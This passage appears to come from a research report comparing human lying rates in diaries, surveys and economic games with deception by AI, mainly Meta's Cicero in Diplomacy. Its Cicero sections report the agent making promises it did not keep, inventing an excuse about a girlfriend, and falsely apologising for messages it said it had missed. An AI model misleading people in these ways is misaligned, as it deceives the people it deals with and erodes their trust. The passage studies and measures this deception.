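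That advantage makes sense, because laboratory studies remove most of what people use to catch lies in everyday life. Levine points out that people do much better when they can check facts, judge whether a story is plausible, and think about the speaker's motives. In the laboratory, they judge strangers on recordings mainly by manner, which is a poor guide because some liars seem honest to nearly everyone and some honest people seem shifty. Diplomacy players could not see or hear each other, but they had the map, weeks of earlier messages and five other people to ask. How much of this a player uses probably varies with skill. Wongkamjan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that skilled players learn to recognise an offer that sounds too good to be true, while typical players struggle to.

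### What a count of suspicions measures

Suppose that a researcher has no sender labels and estimates the lie rate from the messages that receivers suspect. The suspected share is the lies that receivers catch plus the true messages that they wrongly doubt:

$$\text{suspected share} = p \times \text{hit rate} + (1 - p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

With the rates from the test games, the result hardly responds to the amount of lying.

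| True lie rate | Share of messages that receivers would suspect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 12.9% |
| 100% | 20.3% |

Receivers would suspect 5.5% of messages from a player who never lied and 20% from one who lied in every message. The suspected share equals the true lie rate only when the true rate is about 6.4%. Human players lie at around that rate, so the near match between 566 suspicions and 591 lies is largely coincidence, and it would disappear with a player who lied much more or much less.

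Researchers can easily ask people which of an AI system's messages they suspect, but the answers reflect the people's judgment more than the system's honesty. Receivers may distrust the system because its style is odd or because they have guessed that it is a machine, and either would raise the number of suspected messages even if the system told no more lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games with Cicero in which players suspected it more than they suspected one another. In the 2,276 messages between people, receivers correctly identified only five lies.

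Suspicions are even less reliable for picking out individual lies. Only 42 of the 166 messages that receivers suspected in the test games were lies. If a training set were built from receiver labels, about three quarters of its "lies" would be true messages, and a program trained on it would learn what sounds suspicious to Diplomacy players.

### Did labelling change how suspicious the receivers were?

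The study may have distorted the receivers' judgement. Players in an ordinary game don't have to judge each message, and being asked to do so could have made the receivers more or less suspicious than usual.

Truth-default theory predicts that labelling messages for honesty made players more suspicious, since a question about honesty is itself a trigger. If that is right, players in unlabelled games catch fewer than 20% of lies. But Diplomacy players already expect others to lie, so the extra prompt may have added little. Levine and McCornack found in 1990 that warning people about possible deception made them less inclined to believe, but did not remove the inclination. Later work found that suspicion makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Labelling could therefore have helped players catch more lies, but probably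 only by making them doubt more truths as well. According to Peskov, the researchers kept their findings about the language of lies from the players during data collection, which avoided teaching them what to look for.

Receivers may have suspected more messages than they marked as lies. Like senders, they each had about 200 messages to label, which was tedious. "True" was the easy answer, and no bonus rewarded catching a lie. Germany often marked a message as true and then disputed it in writing, which suggests that some labels were careless. Receivers who wanted the $10 prize for successful lies did have one reason to over-report, since marking a rival's messages as lies would lower the rival's total. But receivers marked only about 4% of messages as lies in the training games, so few players can have tried this.

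Receivers could have noticed half of the lies in the test games only if they had recognised about 62 more and carelessly marked them all as true. Missing labels, which affect fewer than 10% of messages in the whole dataset, would change the result less. If a tenth of the lies in the test games had no label and receivers had noticed all of those, the hit rate would rise from 20% to 28%.

As with the sender labels, there is no comparison group, so the size and even the direction of constant labelling's effect are unknown. New studies could easily test for an effect by adding a group of players who label only a random tenth of their messages.

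## How often people lie in daily life and in games for money

Diplomacy players marked about 5% of their messages as lies. Most deception datasets don't show whether that is high or low for people, because they come from experiments whose design largely determines how many statements are lies. This is true of most of the 41 datasets, containing 387,995 statements, that Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) brought together in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*. Better evidence comes from people who kept count of their own lies, and from games in which researchers made lying profitable and then worked out how many people had lied.

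### Lies in a diary

In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 college students and 70 members of the local community to write down every lie they told for a week, along with every social interaction that lasted ten minutes or more. They defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, with or without words. Participants had to record anything they weren't sure counted, and the only lie they could leave out was answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?". The diaries were anonymous, and participants could write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie.

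The students reported 1.96 lies a day, or 0.31 per social interaction, and the community members reported 0.97 a day, or 0.20 per interaction. DePaulo and colleagues describe this as lying in about one interaction in three for the students and one in five for the community members, but the share of interactions that included a lie may be lower, because a person can tell several lies in one interaction.

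The Diplomacy players reported fewer lies per day than the students in the diary study. Each player marked about ten messages per game as lies, or one every three days in a game that lasted a month. The average student would have told nearly 60 lies in a month, though the students were recording their whole social lives and the players only a game. Counting lies per message probably reverses the result. Nobody counted the students' remarks, but if a student made 30 remarks in an average interaction, 0.31 lies per interaction would be about 1% of remarks, a fifth of the Diplomacy rate.

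The instruction to record doubtful cases must have raised the diary figures, but participants had to fill in a form with nine rating scales for each lie, so they probably left some lies out.

The lies were mostly small and had little in common with Italy's campaign against Germany in Diplomacy. In both groups, about a quarter involved pretending to feel more positive than the speaker did, as when someone praises a friend's muffins. People lied more often for their own benefit than for someone else's, except between women, where the two kinds of lie were equally common. Participants said they planned their lies little and worried little about being caught.

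### A few people tell most of the lies

*The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) contradicts the impression, given by the figure of one or two lies a day, that nearly everyone lies a little. The study surveyed 1,000 American adults online, placing its questions about lying among unrelated ones about household products. It defined lying broadly, including small lies and kind ones. Respondents reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, counting lies told face to face separately from those told in other ways.

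Respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies, in line with the diaries. But 59.9% reported none, and 5.3% (53 people) told half of all the lies. Without those 53 people, the average falls to about 0.9. One person reported 53 lies. A respondent who told two lies, close to the average, told more than three quarters of the sample did.

| Lies reported in the past 24 hours | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
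| None | 59.9% |
| 1 to 5 | 32.2% |
| 6 or more | 7.9% |

Earlier studies showed a similar skew but did not emphasize it. When Serota and colleagues reanalyzed the students' diaries from 1996, they found that the seven most frequent liars, 9% of the group, had told 26% of the lies. The skew is milder than in the survey, partly because the diaries covered a week, which gave occasional liars more time to tell a lie. Someone who lies three times a week has no lies to report on most days, which is why 60% of the survey respondents had told no lies that day but only one of the 77 students went a week without lying.

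A single day of data also can't show whether the most frequent liars lie habitually or were having an unusual day. UAB News (2021), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, describes a later study by Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan that followed more than 630 people for 91 days and collected about 116,000 lies. Three quarters of the participants consistently told between zero and two lies a day. About 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than 15, day after day. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in how much they lied, and changes from day to day within each person explained the other 42%.

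In the same 91-day study, lies made up 7% of participants' total communication, slightly more than in Diplomacy. This is the everyday figure most comparable to a share of messages. The difference doesn't mean Diplomacy players are more honest than other people, because almost 90% of the lies in the study were little white lies, which are of limited use in the game.

All these numbers depend on people noticing their own lies and admitting to them. Serota and colleagues expected any bias to be towards under-reporting, since people like to look honest. But the survey's average was similar to that of the diaries, which researchers generally expect to capture more of a sensitive behaviour. The few people who claimed dozens of lies in a day are harder to check. Some may have typed a large number carelessly or for fun, and a handful of such answers would exaggerate the skew.

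The skew matters for any baseline drawn from a small group. If players resembled the survey respondents, four or five of the 84 seats in the 2020 Diplomacy games would have gone to people from the group that tells half of all lies, and the lie rate would depend noticeably on how many of them played. Diplomacy may also attract such people. *Who Lies?* (Kashy and DePaulo, 1996) found that the diary keepers who lied more were more manipulative, more sociable and more concerned with the impression they made. It is unknown whether people who lie often in daily life also lie often in a board game.

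### How to count liars without catching any

Economists prefer not to rely on people to admit their lies. In an experiment that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Heusi introduced in 2008, each participant rolls a die that the experimenter never sees and reports the number. A report of 1 to 5 earns that many Swiss francs and a 6 earns nothing. Participants can falsely report a 5 without risk of being caught.

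Nobody can tell whether a particular report is a lie, but lying can be detected across a large group because a fair die shows each number about a sixth of the time. This table shows hypothetical reports from 600 people.

| Number reported | Pay in francs | Reports expected from honest people | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
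| 4 | 4 | 100 | 132 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 180 |

About 100 people must have rolled a 6, but only 48 said so. Assuming that nobody who rolled a better number claimed a 6, the other 52 lied:

$$\text{liar rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{reports of the worst number}}{\text{expected reports of the worst number}} = 1 - \frac{48}{100} = 52\%$$

The 52% is the share of liars among people who rolled the worst number. They had the most to gain from lying, and people who rolled a 5 had no reason to lie, so 52% is an upper limit for the whole group. The table also has 112 more reports of 4 and 5 than honest rolling would produce, so at least 112 of the 600 reports (19%) must be false. The share of false reports is therefore between 19% and 52%, and we can't narrow that range further from the table.

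A second measure avoids the problem by looking at money. Honest reports would earn 2.50 francs on average and the boldest possible lying would earn 5. These 600 people earned about 3.25, so they took 0.75 of the 2.50 francs that lying could have added:

$$\text{standardized report} = \frac{3.25 - 2.50}{5.00 - 2.50} = 0.30$$

A group of honest people would score about 0, and a group in which everyone claimed the top prize would score 1.

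*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 558 experiments on dishonesty, all of them anonymous, with a real reward and no punishment for lying. In the die-roll experiments, the average liar rate was 52% and the average standardized report was 0.30. When participants tossed a coin for a prize instead, about 30% of those who lost claimed to have won. The gap may be partly because someone whose die roll pays nothing can claim a roll with a moderate payoff, while someone who loses a coin toss must either tell the truth or claim the whole prize.

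*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies in which people privately rolled dice or tossed coins and reported the results. Across more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, the average standardized report was 0.234. This is lower than the average in Gerlach and colleagues' analysis, probably because Abeler and colleagues weighted each person equally, whereas Gerlach's team gave each experiment similar weight. Abeler and colleagues stress that participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to 50 dollars barely changed that share.

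Their own experiments, with more than 1,600 people, suggest why. Participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws won the higher prize. The share of losers who claimed a win was almost 30 percentage points higher when 60% of draws won. Lying paid the same in both cases, but a claimed win was much less suspicious with the 60% urn. Participants exaggerated significantly less in another test, where a computer made the draw and the researchers could recover the true result. Nobody in that test lied to their own disadvantage, which supports the assumption behind the 52%. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people care about both being honest and looking honest.

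### How far to trust the averages

The liar rate uses only a small part of the data. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, examines a study in which 60 Germans tossed a coin four times in private and earned a euro for each tails they reported. About four of them should have thrown no tails. None reported this, so Gerlach and colleagues recorded a liar rate of 100%. But if only half of the people who threw no tails lied, about 15% of groups of 60 would still contain no reports of zero tails.

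The averages also depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. One paper offered people a Lindt chocolate for reporting a winning coin toss, in 16 countries and three versions. Each combination counted as a separate experiment, so this paper supplied 48 of the 163 coin-flip results. The liar rate in them averaged 18%, and counting them as a single experiment would raise the overall coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. Joe and colleagues conclude that there is no true rate of lying about coin tosses for such an average to estimate.

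The meta-analysts accepted several of the criticisms, corrected errors in their data and got lying rates of 50% for dice and 30% for coins, nearly the same as before. These figures still hold as a description of past experiments. The objection that the mix of experiments is arbitrary also still stands, and it matters more for anyone who wants to use 50% as the human rate of lying.

In a different task, people solve number puzzles, mark their own work and collect a payment for each puzzle they say they solved. About 48% of participants claimed more than they had earned, but they claimed only 17% of the puzzles they had failed to solve. Lies in this task are common and mostly small. Gerlach and colleagues note that some false claims may be honest miscounts.

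### Lying to another player

A participant who misreports a die roll takes money from the experimenter, but in a game that the economist Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, the loser is another participant. One player, the sender, sees how much two options would pay each player. The option that is better for the sender is worse for the receiver, who knows none of the amounts. The sender tells the receiver that one of the options will earn the receiver more money, and the receiver then chooses. The researcher knows the payoffs and can check every message, so this game, unlike the die roll, identifies individual liars.

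Gerlach and colleagues found that 51% of senders, on average, sent the false message. Gneezy had already shown that people lie more when they gain more and less when the receiver loses more. Across the 165 experiments, the share of false messages was about one percentage point higher for each extra dollar the sender could gain, and about one point lower for each extra dollar the receiver could lose. Participants and setting made a larger difference. The share was 26 points higher among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, than among students, and 14 points lower in experiments run in everyday settings than in laboratories.

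The economist Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that some senders deceive by telling the truth, because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what they say. Checking messages against payoffs counts these messages as honest, although under the rules of the 2020 Diplomacy study the senders might well have marked them as lies.

Half of the messages in these games are false, ten times the Diplomacy rate. The main reason is probably that each sender gets only one message, and lying in it can earn money. Diplomacy players also write to greet people, gossip and coordinate sincere attacks. If one Diplomacy message in ten offered a real gain from lying, and players lied in half of those, 5% of all their messages would be lies. Nobody has counted how many messages offer such a gain, so this example shows only that equally honest people could produce both rates. Diplomacy players also need their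 neighbours' cooperation again next turn, while the senders in these experiments never deal with the same receiver twice.

### Promises

Some experiments let a player promise to do something before choosing whether to do it. Researchers then count each promise as true or false by comparing it with the later choice. Abeler and colleagues note that making a promise changes what people go on to do, so a broken promise may have been sincere when the player made it, like Austria's promise to hold in Vienna.

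The final of the British game show *Golden Balls* is a similar game with far more money at stake. Two contestants talk to each other and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly everyone has a reason to promise to split. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) found that contestants who spoke conditionally or only implied that they would split were less likely to do so than those who plainly committed to it. People who mean to steal seem to prefer words that they can later defend as true, so counting only explicit broken promises would miss much of this behavior.

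### Which rate suits which AI test

These rates run from less than one lie a day to half of all messages. The differences come largely from what researchers counted and how much people gained by lying, so there is no single human lie rate to compare with an AI system's. In *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, the Max Planck Institute's press release on the 2019 study, Ralph Hertwig likewise says that anyone who wants to gauge how likely people are to be dishonest has to consider the situation and its temptations.

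| What the AI system does in the test | Closest human figures | Unit to use for both |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with people about everyday matters | Diaries and surveys | Lies per conversation |
| Reports how much of a task it completed | Self-marked puzzles | False claims per unfinished task |
| Reports a random result that only it has seen | Die rolls and coin tosses | Liars among those with the worst result |
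| Advises someone whose interests conflict with its own | Sender-receiver games | False messages per message sent |
| Announces a move and then makes it | Promise experiments and game shows | Broken promises per promise |
| Negotiates at length with several players | Diplomacy games with sender labels | Lies per message |

The diary figures for everyday chat include flattery and polite excuses, so a comparable count of an AI system's lies has to include them too. The diary keepers also judged their own statements, so their figures leave out anything they failed to notice or admit. A judge or fact-checker labeling an AI system's statements could still count such cases.

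When an AI system takes the die-roll test, researchers can usually see what result it received. The closer human comparison is therefore the experiment in which a computer made the draw, where people lied less, rather than the 50% from private dice. An AI system that advises an invented partner resembles the senders in experiments where the receiver did not exist. Those senders sent false messages 12 percentage points less often than others, perhaps because some of them suspected the receiver was not real.

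## Human players and Cicero in 24 labelled games

The fairest human comparison for an AI system that negotiates in Diplomacy is people playing in the same games. In their 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play 24 games against Cicero and each other, and label the messages they sent and received.

Meta presented Cicero in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it played 40 games anonymously in an online league, sent 5,277 messages and scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit that December, a Meta researcher posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents", but that it may change its planned moves. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Meta's games in *AI Deception*,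 a survey of AI systems that mislead people, and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar".

### How Cicero chooses what to write

Cicero joins a planner to a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other players will do, and picks orders for Cicero. The language model writes messages to fit an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero plans to give and those it would like the recipient to give. If the intent is to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message might ask for that support.

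The language model needed examples to learn which messages go with which plans. Meta's team had almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, but couldn't pair each message with the orders its sender later gave, because liars' orders don't match their messages. So they trained a second model to work out which orders an honest sender of each message would be planning. They removed from that model's training data the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, which they found by estimating how likely someone was to write a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

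The language model's training data therefore paired a human lie with the plan the liar was pretending to have. During a game, the planner supplied Cicero's real plan, and the language model wrote what an honest player with that plan would write. The team expected this to help Cicero win. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reports that honesty is more common and more useful among strong players, whose long-term plans depend on alliances.

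The method controls only what Cicero writes about orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it gives them little control over explanations and questions. The team removed dishonest turns only from the second model's data, so the language model learned from the whole collection of messages, including small talk and excuses. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, which makes the precaution sound broader than it was.

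Even Cicero's messages about orders sometimes contradicted its plan. Experts judged 93% of the language model's drafts to be consistent with the plan. A filter for drafts that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them in a test, while rejecting 24% of all drafts. These figures suggest that about 3% of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan at the time. The estimate is rough because the experts rated drafts for only 126 situations, which they had picked for being interesting, and because Cicero also had other filters.

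Cicero also recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. A message can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it and be out of date minutes later, like Austria's promise to hold in Vienna. Andrew Goff, a member of the team, wrote in the Reddit session that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes another member, Mike Lewis, who tweeted that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

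### The dispute over its honesty

Park and colleagues count an AI system as deceptive if it regularly leads people into false beliefs that serve some goal other than telling the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions, so they could apply it to transcripts alone. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was reassured, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England after planning the invasion with Germany.

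Meta's account could still hold for this example if Cicero's plan changed from one message to the next. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls that possibility absurd, since an intention that lasts a few seconds is hardly an intention. But the essay also objects to Park and colleagues' rule that a player must keep a commitment for it to count as honest. Someone who agrees to share a flat, then gets a job in another town and says so straight away, has gone back on an agreement without deceiving anyone, but Cicero did not warn its allies.

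The transcripts don't show what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England, though the planner's logs might. The honesty controls probably did little to constrain the promise, because it was conditional and an intent is a list of orders that can't include conditions. Whatever Cicero was planning, England ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero, which is the kind of result Park and colleagues' definition concerns.

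In another of their examples, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player later asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A change of mind could not explain this false statement, because it was not about Cicero's plans. Human players write excuses like this, and the honesty controls did not cover them.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, describes a similar habit in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero had decided to attack an ally, all its draft messages honestly reflected that plan. Another filter then rejected every draft because sending any of them would have hurt Cicero's position, so the ally heard nothing. If the two were still working together afterwards, Cicero quite often began the next turn by apologising and saying that it hadn't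 seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. The ally often forgave it. Zijlstra presumes Cicero picked this up from human players, who often write such things after going quiet.

These examples leave little doubt that Cicero sent false messages and sometimes benefited from them. But people chose them because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happened. Estimating a rate requires applying the same test to every message, which is possible with the 24 games.

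### The set-up of the 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats across the 24 games. A game typically lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each. The players exchanged 27,665 messages, 7,395 written by people and 20,270 by Cicero.

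In Meta's games, opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI system. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players beforehand that a computer was taking part and asked them to guess which opponents were human. Players marked each message they sent as truth, lie or neutral, and each message they received as truth or lie. They applied the broader standard of deception described earlier, so hedging or a broken commitment could count as a lie. The published totals count only messages marked as lies, so a doubtful message marked "neutral" doesn't raise the lie rate.

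Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, apparently more through tactics than through its messages. The researchers also ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of message added only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages copied from old games. Cicero's victories are therefore poor evidence that it deceived people well.

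| Sender and receiver | Messages | Marked as lies by sender | Suspected by receiver | Broken commitments detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | no label | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | no label | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | no label | no label | 77 (0.58%) |

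### Recounting the human lies

The human lie rates in this table differ from the published ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts of lies by all 7,395 messages that people sent, and get 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other people. But people wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, because Cicero held more of the seats. To find out how often people lied when they were writing to a particular kind of player, each count needs its own denominator:

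$$\frac{273}{5{,}151} = 5.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{45}{2{,}276} = 2.0\%$$

People still lied to Cicero more often than to each other, but the ratio was 2.7, compared with the six that the published percentages suggest. The denominators for the two rates add up to 7,427, which is 32 more than the total for human messages. Cicero's two counts add up to 9 more than its total. The researchers don't explain these differences, but removing the 32 messages from either group would leave both rates unchanged to one decimal place.

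Wongkamjan and colleagues think that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. The players were partly right, since Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. People may also have lied to Cicero more because it was usually the strongest player on the board, which gave them more cause to plot against it. Some may have singled it out for being a machine. Brown and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the AI agent to attack it.

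The 2.0% deception rate between human players is well below the 5% in the 2020 games, even though these players used a broader definition of deception. They probably marked some messages as neutral that the 2020 players would have had to call lies. They also had three hours to play, while many of the 2020 players had weeks, and they were offered no prize for successful lies and shared a dangerous opponent. The data can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the lower rate.

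Overall, people marked 4.3% of their messages as lies. This is close to the 2020 figure mostly by chance, because the combined rate depends on how many seats Cicero held. With fewer Cicero seats, it would have moved towards 2%.

### Detecting broken commitments

Cicero did not label its messages, so the researchers needed a measure that worked the same way for people and for Cicero. They chose broken commitments, an idea from Kramár and colleagues' *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). The AI agents in that paper negotiated through a fixed protocol of proposed moves, where a program can read a promise directly, whereas in ordinary English it first has to find the promise.

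Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark up 8,878 utterances from human games in Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. About half contained no planned move, and only 598 gave full information. The rest left out something such as the type of unit or its location, which a human player would fill in from the map. A parser trained on these examples scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators, up from 22.8 before any training on Diplomacy messages.

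The detector then flags a message if the sender's final orders lack a move that the message promised.

Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counts as a commitment. If England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and Germany accepts but sends the fleet to Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

To test the detector, experts looked for lies in 4,792 messages.

| | Detector flagged it | Detector did not flag it | Total |
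|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts marked it a lie** | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| **Experts did not** | 19 | 4,745 | 4,764 |
| **Total** | 39 | 4,753 | 4,792 |

Precision was 20 out of 39, or 0.51, so about half of the detector's flags were wrong. Recall (the hit rate) was 20 out of 28, or 0.71. Because both figures rest on few cases, precision could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.66, and recall from about 0.53 to 0.85.

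Some of the mistakes came from the parser. Turkey made an offer that depended on Italy retreating from Serbia, and Italy answered that it would do so if it lost the province. The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, which Italy then appeared to break. The detector also misses promises of alliance, because they don't specify a move. It looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a longer exchange. A broken promise that it correctly detects can also turn out not to be a lie. France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved in, perhaps after a change of mind.

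The detector's errors matter because the differences between the rates are small. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the messages that the experts considered honest. If that error rate were the same for every sender, and the detector caught 71% of the real cases, the true rates would be about 0.5% for Cicero writing to people, 1.2% for people writing to Cicero and 1.6% between people. The gap in Cicero's favour would then be wider than in the raw figures. It would shrink if the parser misread people more often than Cicero, which is quite possible, since Cicero's messages start from a list of complete orders and people leave things out. The study gives the detector's accuracy only for all senders together.

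A second problem is that the rates of broken commitments, 1.2% for people and 0.76% for Cicero, are per message, and Cicero wrote more messages. In conversations between people and Cicero, the detector found 63 broken commitments in people's 5,151 messages and 53 in Cicero's 6,960. Much of the gap between the rates comes from the difference in message numbers, and chance could easily produce a difference of ten broken commitments. Over a whole game, someone negotiating with Cicero would have met nearly as many broken commitments as Cicero did. A rate per commitment would be a better measure, but the study doesn't report how many commitments each side made. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but for broken commitments the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

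### Why people suspected Cicero more

Receivers had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of other people's. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. People also seem to have acted on their distrust. They adopted about 11% of the moves that Cicero tried to persuade them to make, compared with 21% when another person tried.

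Even if receivers had suspected all 53 of the commitments Cicero broke, that would explain only 53 of their 1,005 suspicions. A receiver who labels a message as it arrives also can't yet know whether the sender will keep the promise in it.

A high rate of other lies is not enough to explain the suspicion of Cicero either. Between people, receivers caught 5 of the 45 lies (11%) and wrongly suspected 157 of the 2,231 other messages (7%). If they had judged Cicero the same way, they would have suspected only 11% of its messages even if all of them had been lies. With so few lies in the sample, the real hit rate could be higher, but even at the 20% hit rate in the 2020 test games, Cicero would have had to lie in more than half of its messages to draw as much suspicion as it did. It is far more likely that people judged Cicero by a harsher standard or found more to object to in its messages.

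Warning players about the bot could easily have produced the harsher standard. They were trying to work out who was a machine, and they got good at it. The F-score of their guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. In Meta's 40 games, where players had not been warned, nobody wrote a message during play that showed they took Cicero for an AI. Those players didn't label the messages they received, though, so there is no suspicion rate for an undisclosed Cicero. Labelled games in which only some players know that a bot is present would test this explanation.

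Faulty messages probably contributed as well. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans or didn't fit the state of the game. In the supplement, Brown and colleagues report tuning their nonsense filters on 1,448 messages, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. The filters caught 90% of the nonsense and rejected 63% of all the messages, so roughly 6% of the messages that got through would still have been nonsense. The rate in the finished system may have been higher or lower. Receivers in the 24 games could choose only between truth and lie, and a message about a nonexistent fleet is hard to mark as true. A few per cent of such messages could account for a good part of the seven-point gap.

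The number of messages is a weaker explanation. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat per game, and people sent about 107. That helps explain why people marked so many of Cicero's messages as lies, but not why they marked a larger share of them. Volume could still affect the share indirectly, because a player who writes more has more chances to contradict itself, and the plan behind Cicero's messages could change with each one.

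Some of the suspicion was surely deserved. Anyone who had read the excuse about an unseen message two or three times would have been right to doubt it, and Zijlstra says it stopped working when Cicero repeated it to the same player. The detector would have missed both the excuse and the silence before it, because neither contains a promised move.

In four of the games, experts also judged the messages that people received and marked 12 of 1,868 as lies. The receivers had suspected 5 of those 12 (42%) and 15% of the others, so their suspicions were not random. But 284 of the 289 messages they suspected looked honest to the experts.

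### The missing sender labels

Cicero's lie rate, as defined in the 2020 dataset, is unknown. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, asked in USC Information Sciences Institute's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, "How much deception is the AI model doing?" The 24 games don't answer his question. Cicero looks about twice as dishonest as a person when judged by receivers' suspicions and about half as dishonest when judged by broken commitments per message, but neither measures the same thing as a sender's label.

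In the same four games, human players marked 75 of their 1,611 messages as lies, and experts marked 16. Only three messages appear in both groups, so the experts missed 72 lies that players admitted to and marked 13 messages that the senders had not. The experts' marks would put the human lie rate at 1.0%, compared with 4.7% from the players' own labels. There is no reason to expect a count of broken commitments to be more accurate for Cicero.

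A later program by Wongkamjan and colleagues looks for suspicious offers without waiting for the orders. It uses Cicero's estimates of the players' prospects to calculate what the receiver seems to gain by accepting an offer, what the receiver would lose if the sender then betrayed them, and what the sender would gain. Of the messages it flagged in the 2020 games, 95% were lies. But it was trained on people's labels and works only on offers of specific moves, so it couldn't supply labels for Cicero's excuses.

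The planner's records are a more promising source. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents during the 24 games to measure whether messages changed anyone's plans. If they logged the plan behind every message, they could check whether Cicero was planning something else when it made a promise. For promises about moves, this would be better evidence than a human sender's label, because it wouldn't depend on the sender admitting a lie. It would not cover claims about other things, such as girlfriends, unseen messages or friendship.

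### Later games

No published study up to December 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, human players in the same games, and labels for both sides. Two later projects come close in some respects.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes twelve games with 41 people, in which Cicero suggested moves and messages to the human players. Beginners accepted more of its advice than veterans did, and both groups took advice about moves more readily than advice about messages. A lie in these games would be hard to attribute, since Cicero may have written it and a person decided to send it.

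*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) covers newer language models, but the models played against copies of themselves, and the researchers compared their messages with those of people in separate games. They compared eight negotiation tactics, which language models identified in the messages. To check this method, three experts labelled the tactics by hand in 128 messages from the 2020 dataset. The labels don't record whether a sender meant to deceive, and because the people and models never played each other, the study can't show whether people believe a model's lies more or less readily than a person's.

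## Human Mafia games as a yardstick for GPT-4o

In the party game Mafia, researchers can tell from the rules who is trying to mislead the others, so they don't need players to mark their own lies. Dmitry Davidoff designed the game in the 1980s, and many people know it as Werewolf. Each player secretly receives a role. A few are Mafia members, who know each other, and the majority are ordinary townspeople, called bystanders. At night the Mafia picks a victim, who leaves the game. By day the remaining players discuss who the Mafia members might be and vote one person out. The bystanders win by voting out the whole Mafia, and the Mafia wins once it makes up half of the remaining players.

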